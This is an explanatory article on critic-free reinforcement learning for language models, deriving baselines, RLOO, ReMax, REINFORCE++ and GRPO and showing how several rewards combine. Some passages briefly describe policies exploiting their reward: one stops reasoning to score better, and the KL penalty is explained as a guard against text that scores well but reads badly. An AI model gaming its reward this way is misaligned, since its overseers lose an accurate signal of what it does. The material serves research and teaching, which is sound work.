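# Reinforcement learning without a critic for language models, and how it combines several rewards

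## Rewards, baselines and critics

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model then writes answers to a set of prompts, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters according to how well those answers score. Early systems mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The open-source community has since largely abandoned critics (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*) and instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. This comparison is simple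 with one reward, but when there are several, such as correctness, safety and length, developers must combine the scores into the single number that drives the update, and methods differ in how they do this.

### The language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of a complete response $y$ is therefore a product:

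$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy here is the language model, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response, also called a rollout or completion, is one complete output sampled from the model.

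Reinforcement learning for language models is unusual by textbook standards. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the differences: the policy starts as a capable pretrained model, the response does not usually determine the next prompt, and the whole response usually gets a single score. For an answer of two thousand tokens, that score does not show how much each token contributed.

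The score comes from one of two kinds of scorer. A reward model is another network, which developers train on human judgements of which response is better. A verifier is a program that checks something definite, for instance whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, and returns 1 or 0. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score from either. Training looks for parameters that maximise its average over prompts and responses:

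$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

### The policy gradient

To increase $J$ one needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. Differentiating directly gives a sum of $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over every response the model could possibly write. Nobody can compute that sum. Nor can sampling estimate it as it stands, because, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the expression does not have the form of an average under the policy. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$ puts it in that form:

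$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

This is the policy gradient. Each training step samples some responses, scores them, multiplies each score by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and moves the parameters in the direction of the average. The factor multiplying each score is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token, all multiplied by the same reward. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

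### Why subtract a baseline

If the scorer gives marks between 0 and 10, training pushes up the probability of almost every sampled response, including bad ones. On average this does no harm, because probabilities sum to one, so the responses pushed up more gain probability at the expense of the rest. But each training step uses only a handful of responses, so its update is far from the average.

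In a toy example, a model with one parameter chooses between two responses. The probability of the first is a logistic function of the parameter and is currently one half. The first response scores 10 and the second 9. The derivative of the log-probability is $+\tfrac12$ for the first and $-\tfrac12$ for the second, so drawing the first gives an update of $+5$ and drawing the second an update of $-4.5$. The average update is $+0.25$, which correctly favours the first response, but each update is about twenty times that size, and the one from the second response points the wrong way. Subtracting 9.5 from both scores makes the update $+0.25$ whichever response is drawn.

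Lambert attributes the noise in training real models to the small number of sampled responses and the randomness of generation, and notes that it gets worse when most scores are 0 or 1. The remedy is still to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward $R(x,y)$. The difference, $R(x,y) - b$, is the advantage, which multiplies the update. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

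Subtracting a baseline would be useless if it changed where training was heading. It does not, and the proof takes two lines. For a fixed prompt, the baseline contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$
$$= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

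The first line moves $b$ outside the average, which is valid only if, given the prompt, $b$ is independent of the response whose reward it is subtracted from (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). A constant or any function of the prompt meets this condition. So does anything computed from *other* responses to the same prompt, because the responses are drawn independently. Leave-one-out methods such as RLOO rely on this independence.

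The proof also assumes that the model generating the responses is the same as the model being trained. Large training systems often break this assumption, because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients disagree slightly on the probabilities, or because the generating copy is a few updates out of date. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) show in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that giving every response a reward of 1, which should have no effect on average, then systematically pushes the trained model towards the generating copy. They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the number game Countdown while deliberately perturbing the generating copy's weights. Training was least stable with raw rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable with rewards centred on the average for each prompt. Under these conditions, the choice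 of baseline affects the expected update as well as the noise.

### PPO and its critic

A natural baseline is the value, $V(s_t)$, which is the average reward the policy would earn by continuing from $s_t$, the prompt plus the tokens so far. It isn't known exactly, so PPO trains a network, called the critic, to predict it by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, an ideal critic would output the probability of eventual success given the text so far, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking the Critic*.

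A critic can give each token its own advantage. Say it predicts 0.5 before a line of algebra and 0.2 after it. One estimate of that line's advantage is the change, $-0.3$, which puts the blame where the critic sees the damage but inherits whatever the critic gets wrong. Another is the final reward minus the earlier prediction. If the solution somehow comes out right, that gives $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$, which relies much less on the critic but credits this line with everything that happened afterwards. PPO usually blends the two through generalised advantage estimation:

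$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (language-model training normally sets it to 1, which means no discount). At $\lambda = 0$, only the step-by-step changes in the critic's predictions count, and at $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Values in between balance the critic's errors against noise.

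PPO's other main idea deals with reuse. Generating responses is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the old policy drew it:

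$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Left alone, this correction permits very large updates, so PPO clips the ratio and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right].$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy drew a token with probability 0.10, a positive advantage makes the objective increase with the token's probability up to 0.12 and stay flat beyond that. With a negative advantage, the objective is flat below 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the clip one-sided, so a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.05 still gets the full gradient to raise it.

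*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robot-control tasks, with three random seeds each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was $-0.39$, worse than random, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so the results are only weak direct evidence about language models, but the clipped objective is also used to train those models.

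Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio past the limit, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that it does not bound the ratio itself. Updates for other tokens can still push a token's ratio well outside the range. If training takes only one gradient step per batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

### The KL penalty and the bill

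A second restraint works over the whole run. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers set aside a frozen copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

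The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours text to which the reference model assigns low probability. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is used because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised far enough against its score will produce text that scores well but reads badly. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while critic-free GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert notes that many training runs on verifiable problems now omit the penalty.

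Training with a critic uses up to four networks: the policy, the reference model, the critic and, if there is no verifier, a reward model. The reference and reward models only need to run, but the critic must be trained, so its gradients and optimiser statistics also take up memory. The critic is usually as large as the policy, which doubles the memory for parameters, according to *SPPO* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving from removing the critic at close to half of a run's memory.

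That figure depends on the critic being full-sized, but the critic can be smaller. *SPPO* pairs a policy of 7 billion parameters with a critic of 1.5 billion, and *HiPER* (2026) found that a moderately smaller critic stayed competitive on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Besides using memory, critics for language models have a reputation for poor estimates, and researchers have not settled on a good way to train them.

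### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Without a critic, the trainer can compute the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them, and compares each score with the others. The group's average reward estimates how well the policy does on that prompt, which is what a critic would predict before the first token. If a hard problem yields scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the one success is well above the average, and if an easy problem yields 1, 1, 1 and 0, the one failure is well below it. RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline, while GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

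Without a critic, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a sound first half is treated the same as a blunder that follows it. A group of responses that all score the same provides no training signal. The method also needs several responses per prompt, while PPO can work with one. Whether dropping the critic is worthwhile depends on the setting. Wei and colleagues find that critics are still worth using at small compute budgets.

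### Several rewards at once

People want several things from an assistant, including helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refuses every request is harmless but not helpful, while one that answers everything in full will sometimes help with things it should not. Each scorer also measures only part of what people want. A program that checks sums does not measure tone, and a reward model trained on preferences may give a fluent wrong answer a high score. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

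Other rewards are meant to stop a policy from exploiting the main one. Many recipes add a length penalty, for example, but a policy can also exploit a reward by shortening its responses. When Li and colleagues used a critic's score as the reward, longer responses received lower scores even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning altogether.

With $K$ objectives, each response receives a reward vector $(r_1, \dots, r_K)$, one score per objective. The policy gradient has room for only one multiplier. The plainest way to get it is the weighted sum, which papers call linear scalarisation:

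$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

The weights set a fixed trade-off between the rewards. If safety has weight 3 and helpfulness weight 1, one point of safety always counts as much as three points of helpfulness, whatever the prompt.

Pareto dominance compares reward vectors without such a rate. One response dominates another if it is no worse on any reward and better on at least one. The responses that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, and switching between two of them with different scores always lowers at least one reward. Researchers apply the same terms to whole policies, using each policy's average reward on each objective.

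Ranking responses by weighted sum only partly agrees with the Pareto front. If all the weights are positive, the response with the highest sum is always on the front, because any response that dominated it would have a higher sum. But a response on the front may not have the highest sum under any positive weights. Among the reward vectors (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), for example, nothing dominates (4, 4), but one of the other two always has a higher sum. This difference is smaller for policies, because a policy that gives each of the two extreme responses half the time averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4), though people may not want such a policy.

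### The four-answer example

An invented example shows how rules for combining rewards differ. Someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the policy writes four answers. One scorer rates helpfulness from 0 to 10, and another gives 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Answer A has the fullest instructions but recommends mixing two products that together give off toxic gas. The other three are safe and progressively less helpful.

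| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A is the most helpful answer and the only unsafe one. B dominates C and D because it is equally safe and more helpful. No answer dominates A, because none is as helpful, and none dominates B, because only A is more helpful and A is less safe. The Pareto front therefore consists of A and B, and dominance alone doesn't determine which is better.

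The unweighted sum ranks A, the toxic-gas answer, first. This is partly because helpfulness varies by 6 points across the four answers and safety by only 1, so equal weights give safety little influence. With the weight on helpfulness held at 1, B overtakes A once the weight on safety exceeds 2, and A drops to last place only when that weight exceeds 6.

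## RLOO and other methods that subtract a baseline

Without a critic to estimate the baseline, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) computes it from the other responses in the group, ReMax from one extra response, and REINFORCE++ from the whole training batch. RLOO and ReMax keep the plain policy gradient that Williams published in 1992 and change only the number that multiplies it, while REINFORCE++ uses its advantage in PPO's clipped objective.

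### From a running average to leave-one-out

The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Williams. It needs no extra responses, but it is the same for every prompt, and rewards differ a lot between prompts, so much of the update depends on which prompt came up. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from −14.25 to 7.25 within one small batch when training Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. If the running average is −3, a prompt whose answers score between 2 and 4 gives them all a positive advantage, and one whose answers score between −10 and −8 gives them all a negative advantage.

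RLOO compares a response only with others to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the baseline for response $i$ is the mean reward of the other $G-1$:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Write $\bar R$ for the mean of the whole group. The other responses' rewards add up to $G\bar R - R_i$, so

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{G\bar R - R_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - \bar R).$$

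The advantage is a response's reward minus the group's mean reward, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the group's size. With two responses the factor is 2, so each response's advantage is its reward minus the other's. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

The stretching factor matters because a response's own reward is part of the group mean. The mean of the other responses is independent of the response it applies to, so RLOO's estimate is unbiased. If the trainer subtracts $\bar R$ instead, the terms from other responses still vanish on average, but a share $1/G$ of the response's own reward cancels:

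$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\nabla_\theta J$$

Subtracting the plain group mean introduces only a mild bias. With four responses in the group, the average update points in the right direction but is three quarters of the right size. Multiplying it by 4/3 or raising the learning rate would correct this.

RLOO requires $G$ generations and $G$ scorings per prompt, and uses each response both in the update and in the baselines for the other responses. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) named their paper *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* after this double use. They trained a network to propose routes for the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest tour through a set of points) and reached the same performance with less data by sampling several routes per map. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete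 Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), the same researchers trace the idea to VIMCO, a 2016 method for a different objective. They also measured the logarithm of the gradient's variance for a small model of handwritten digits, using four samples. It was 13.81 with no baseline, 8.48 with a baseline from separate samples, and 7.06 with leave-one-out. The name RLOO was in use by the time of *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021), which also credits a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles.

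### A whole response as one action

Ahmadian and colleagues applied RLOO to language models in February 2024, when PPO was the standard algorithm for training on human preferences. They argued that PPO solves problems that hardly arise in this kind of training. A robot controller starts from random behaviour, so its updates are large and noisy, whereas a language model has already been pretrained and taught to imitate good answers, and at each step it gives most of the probability to a few tokens.

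They tested this by changing parts of PPO. Each reduction in $\lambda$, from 1.0 down to 0, made PPO rely more on its critic and less on the final reward, and lowered the reward the policy reached. Turning off clipping did no harm, and when clipping was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

Ahmadian and colleagues also argued for treating the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action, because each token is simply added to the existing text, with no outside randomness, and the reward model scores only finished responses. PPO instead treats each token as an action and each unfinished text as a new state. With one action per response, a single baseline serves the whole response, whereas PPO's critic makes a new prediction at every token. Every token's update also uses the KL penalty for the whole response, whereas PPO counts only the penalty from that token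 onward.

The experiments used a summarisation dataset and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with two open base models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. GPT-4 compared each trained model's output with a reference response. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
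| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Across three settings, RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but little of that gain came from treating the whole response as one action. A token-level policy gradient that keeps PPO's learned baseline, but drops clipping and sets $\lambda$ to 1, beat PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Treating the whole response as one action and using a running average of rewards as the baseline added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Leave-one-out with two responses added another 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9, though it also doubled the number of responses. Going from two responses to four raised the average across the three settings only from 61.3 to 61.9.

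The PPO run on Llama may have gone wrong, since its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO. The 32-point gap is therefore weak evidence about PPO in general. GPT-4 was also the only judge, with no check against human raters. Because even RLOO's responses were only about 60 tokens long, the results don't show whether assigning credit token by token matters in a chain of reasoning thousands of tokens long.

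Ahmadian and colleagues also compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples a group of responses and trains only on the best one. RLOO averaged 61.3 with two responses, while RAFT averaged 59.5 with four. They attribute the difference to RLOO using every sample, including the poor ones that RAFT discards. Lambert's textbook still gives RLOO its own section in the November 2026 version.

### ReMax and the greedy response

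ReMax, published four months before *Back to Basics*, needs only one comparison. The policy samples a response $y$ in the usual way, then writes a second one, $\hat y$, by taking the most probable token at every step. The reward of this greedy response is the baseline:

$$A = R(x,y) - R(x,\hat y), \qquad \hat y_t = \arg\max_{v}\, \pi_\theta(v \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

The greedy response depends on the prompt and the current parameters but not on the random draw that produced $y$, so the estimate is unbiased. The greedy baseline predates language-model training; Kool and colleagues credit it to a 2017 paper on image captioning.

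ReMax generates two responses per prompt but trains only on the sampled one. RLOO with a group of two generates as much text and trains on both responses, which is why Ahmadian and colleagues preferred it. If generating a response takes time $t_{\text{gen}}$ and a training pass through one model takes $t_{\text{back}}$, PPO needs $t_{\text{gen}} + 2t_{\text{back}}$ because it trains two networks, while ReMax needs $2t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{back}}$. ReMax is therefore faster per step when generating is quicker than training. Generating was quicker for Li and colleagues, who used sequences of 512 tokens. With ReMax, one pass over 33,000 samples took 1.8 hours on four GPUs, compared with 2.9 for PPO, partly because PPO had to move some of its data out of GPU memory to fit. The extra response adds more time in reasoning tasks, where long generations can take up most of the training time.

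ReMax and PPO produced about equally good policies. GPT-4 preferred the ReMax model to the starting model on 81.4% of 805 prompts, and preferred the PPO model to the starting model on 78.3%.

The greedy response can be much better or worse than the average sampled response, which gives nearly every sample a negative advantage in the first case and a positive one in the second. Li and colleagues analysed the simplest case, a choice between two responses with positive rewards. The greedy baseline reduces noise as long as the better response has a probability of at most one half, but it can add noise once that response dominates. They consider this acceptable because by then further training risks overfitting to the reward model. In 2026, *SPPO* still compared its method with ReMax on reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

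### REINFORCE++ and the whole batch

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, went down to a single response per prompt. They subtract the KL penalty from the reward, then apply batch normalisation, using the mean and standard deviation of all the advantages in the batch:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is the reward after the penalty, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each response is still part of its own baseline, but in a batch of 1,024 it contributes only about 0.1% of it. The batch can also cover 1,024 different prompts, whereas RLOO with groups of four would cover 256.

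In exchange, the baseline again ignores the prompt. The four answers about the blocked drain had total rewards of 8, 7, 5 and 3. If the batch average were 2, REINFORCE++ would reinforce any of them, including D, the least helpful.

For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues therefore offer a second version with groups. It subtracts the group mean from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch:

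$$A'_i = R_i - \bar R, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A'_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A')}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A') + \varepsilon}$$

The deviations in each group sum to zero, so the batch mean of $A'$ is also zero and the second step only divides. Like RLOO, this version needs $G$ generations per prompt.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, with a reward model built from about 700,000 human preferences. They scored the trained models on a benchmark of difficult chat requests.

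| Method | What it subtracts from the reward | Responses generated per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | Mean of the batch | 1 | 46.7 |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy response | 2 | 45.1 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | 4 | 44.6 |

GRPO, with four responses per prompt, scored 46.8. All four methods scored within about two points of each other on a single benchmark, which is weak evidence for any ranking but better evidence that one response per prompt can be enough for general chat training.

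When a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve maths problems with Python, the group version averaged 24.1% across five competition sets, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. A more extreme test used only 30 training problems, all from a 2024 maths competition. GRPO learned to solve 95% of them but only 0.4% of the problems from the 2025 competition, even with sixteen attempts at each. REINFORCE++, which sampled groups but normalised over the batch, solved 71% of the training problems and, with sixteen attempts, 40% of the new ones. Few developers would train on 30 problems, so the gap in ordinary use is probably much smaller. Hu and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a later study with 16,000 GPU-hours of experiments, which found batch normalisation only "slightly superior" to GRPO's normalisation within each prompt.

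### Adding rewards before or after the baseline

With several rewards, a trainer could add them up first and compute one advantage, or compute an advantage for each reward and add those. For RLOO the order makes no difference. If $R_i = \sum_k w_k r_{k,i}$, where $r_{k,i}$ is response $i$'s score on objective $k$, the mean of the sum is the sum of the means, and

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\Big(\sum_k w_k r_{k,i} - \sum_k w_k \bar r_k\Big) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k).$$

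The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the advantages that RLOO would compute from each reward alone. ReMax has the same property, because the difference between two weighted sums is the weighted sum of the differences. In both methods the advantage is linear in the reward, so doubling one reward's weight exactly doubles its contribution to the advantage.

The four-answer example shows this with both weights at 1. Under RLOO, A's total is 8 and the others average 5, a difference of +3. For helpfulness alone, A scores 8 and the others average 4, a difference of +4. For safety alone, A scores 0 and the others average 1, a difference of −1. For ReMax, assume the greedy answer is safe and scores 5 for helpfulness, a total of 6.

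| Answer | Total reward | RLOO, helpfulness only | RLOO, safety only | RLOO, total | ReMax, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +4.00 | −1.00 | +3.00 | +2 |
| B | 7 | +1.33 | +0.33 | +1.67 | +1 |
| C | 5 | −1.33 | +0.33 | −1.00 | −1 |
| D | 3 | −4.00 | +0.33 | −3.67 | −3 |

Both methods reinforce answer A, which produces toxic gas, the most and make the safe answers C and D less likely. The baseline cannot prevent this because it doesn't change how the unweighted sum ranks the answers. ReMax subtracts the same amount from all four totals, and RLOO also multiplies the results by a positive constant.

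A larger safety weight helps, but it must be larger than the weight needed to rank B above A. Under RLOO, A's advantage is 4 minus the safety weight, so it turns negative only when the weight exceeds 4. At a weight of 3, B already ranks above A, but A's advantage is still +1, so the update reinforces the unsafe answer, though less than it reinforces B, whose advantage is +2.33. Under ReMax, with the same greedy answer, the threshold is 3.

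Linearity also means that the reward that varies most among the responses being compared dominates. Adding 100 to every helpfulness score would change nothing, because the baseline would rise by 100 as well. Scoring helpfulness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 would raise A's RLOO advantage to +39, and the 1-point penalty for being unsafe would have little effect. A similar mismatch is likely when developers add a 0-or-1 check to a reward model whose scores are as spread out as those Li and colleagues saw.

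Batch normalisation doesn't correct the mismatch. If the trainer adds the rewards first, the group version of REINFORCE++ starts from deviations of +2.25, +1.25, −0.75 and −2.75. If the batch standard deviation is 2, the advantages are about +1.13, +0.63, −0.38 and −1.38. Helpfulness still counts four times as much as safety in A's advantage, as in RLOO. The trainer divides the deviations for every other prompt in the batch by the same 2, so a prompt whose answers differ little in total reward keeps its small advantages. GRPO would instead divide them by that prompt's own small spread.

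## GRPO and the effect of dividing by the group's spread

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) computes the same advantage as RLOO, up to a constant factor, and then divides it by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which became the usual method for training reasoning models after DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-R1. This division changes how much each prompt counts, and researchers disagree about whether to keep it.

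### The method step by step

One round of GRPO goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes $G$ responses to each prompt in a batch, and the trainer keeps a copy of that policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. A reward model or verifier scores the responses, which gives rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group mean $\bar R$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$.
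4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.
5. The trainer takes one or more gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective.

In symbols, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

and the objective for one prompt is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big].$$

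Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of that response. The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model. It equals $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy.

DeepSeek tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions. Training used about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 responses to each, scored by a trained reward model. The trainer took only one gradient step per batch of responses, so clipping had no effect. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). It also rose by 6.4 and 4.2 points on two Chinese-language benchmarks outside the training data.

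The same researchers found that GRPO did better on a 1.3-billion-parameter model than a simpler method that trains only on correct responses and reinforces them all equally. A variant of GRPO in which the reward model scores each reasoning step did better still. In that variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages. Most later work uses one score per response.

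### Right-or-wrong rewards

The effect of the division is easiest to see when a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the success rate in the group. The mean reward is then $p$, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

A correct response is $1-p$ above the mean and a wrong one is $p$ below it. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives

$$\hat A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}} = -\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

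For groups of eight responses, the advantages are:

| Correct responses | Success, GRPO | Failure, GRPO | Success, no division | Failure, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

A lone success on a hard prompt gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure on an easy prompt gets a large negative one. But the average absolute advantage in a group is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of successes, and this is largest for an even split. *What Broke & Why* says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true only of the rarer outcome in each group.

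The total update for a prompt shows the effect more clearly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. A share $p$ of the group is correct, so before any clipping or KL penalty the update is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\;\bar s_+ - (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\bar s_- = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

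Without the division, the same sum gives $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. With or without it, the update points from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, and its multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly. As the split becomes less even, the multiplier shrinks faster without the division. For a group with one success in eight, it is 44% of its value at an even split without the division and 66% with it.

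### The bias towards easy and hard prompts

Averaged over many groups, the update without the division follows the gradient of $p$, so training maximises the average success rate over prompts, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes the objective. For large groups, the update follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big),$$

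a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Researchers call this the difficulty bias.

To estimate the size of this effect, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each over 64 attempts. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Extreme problems would account for 13.9% of the total size of the updates without the division, and 24.7% with it if the groups were very large.

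The shift is much smaller in groups of eight, from 14.3% to 17.0% in a simulated training run. A group of eight from an extreme problem is often all wrong or all correct, so every advantage is zero with or without the division. The simulation had 6,000 prompts with success rates drawn from Big-Math. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not affect another. The division also at least doubles every nonzero advantage, because $\sigma$ for a right-or-wrong reward is never above 0.5, so part of the faster progress may come from larger steps.

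### Groups with equal scores

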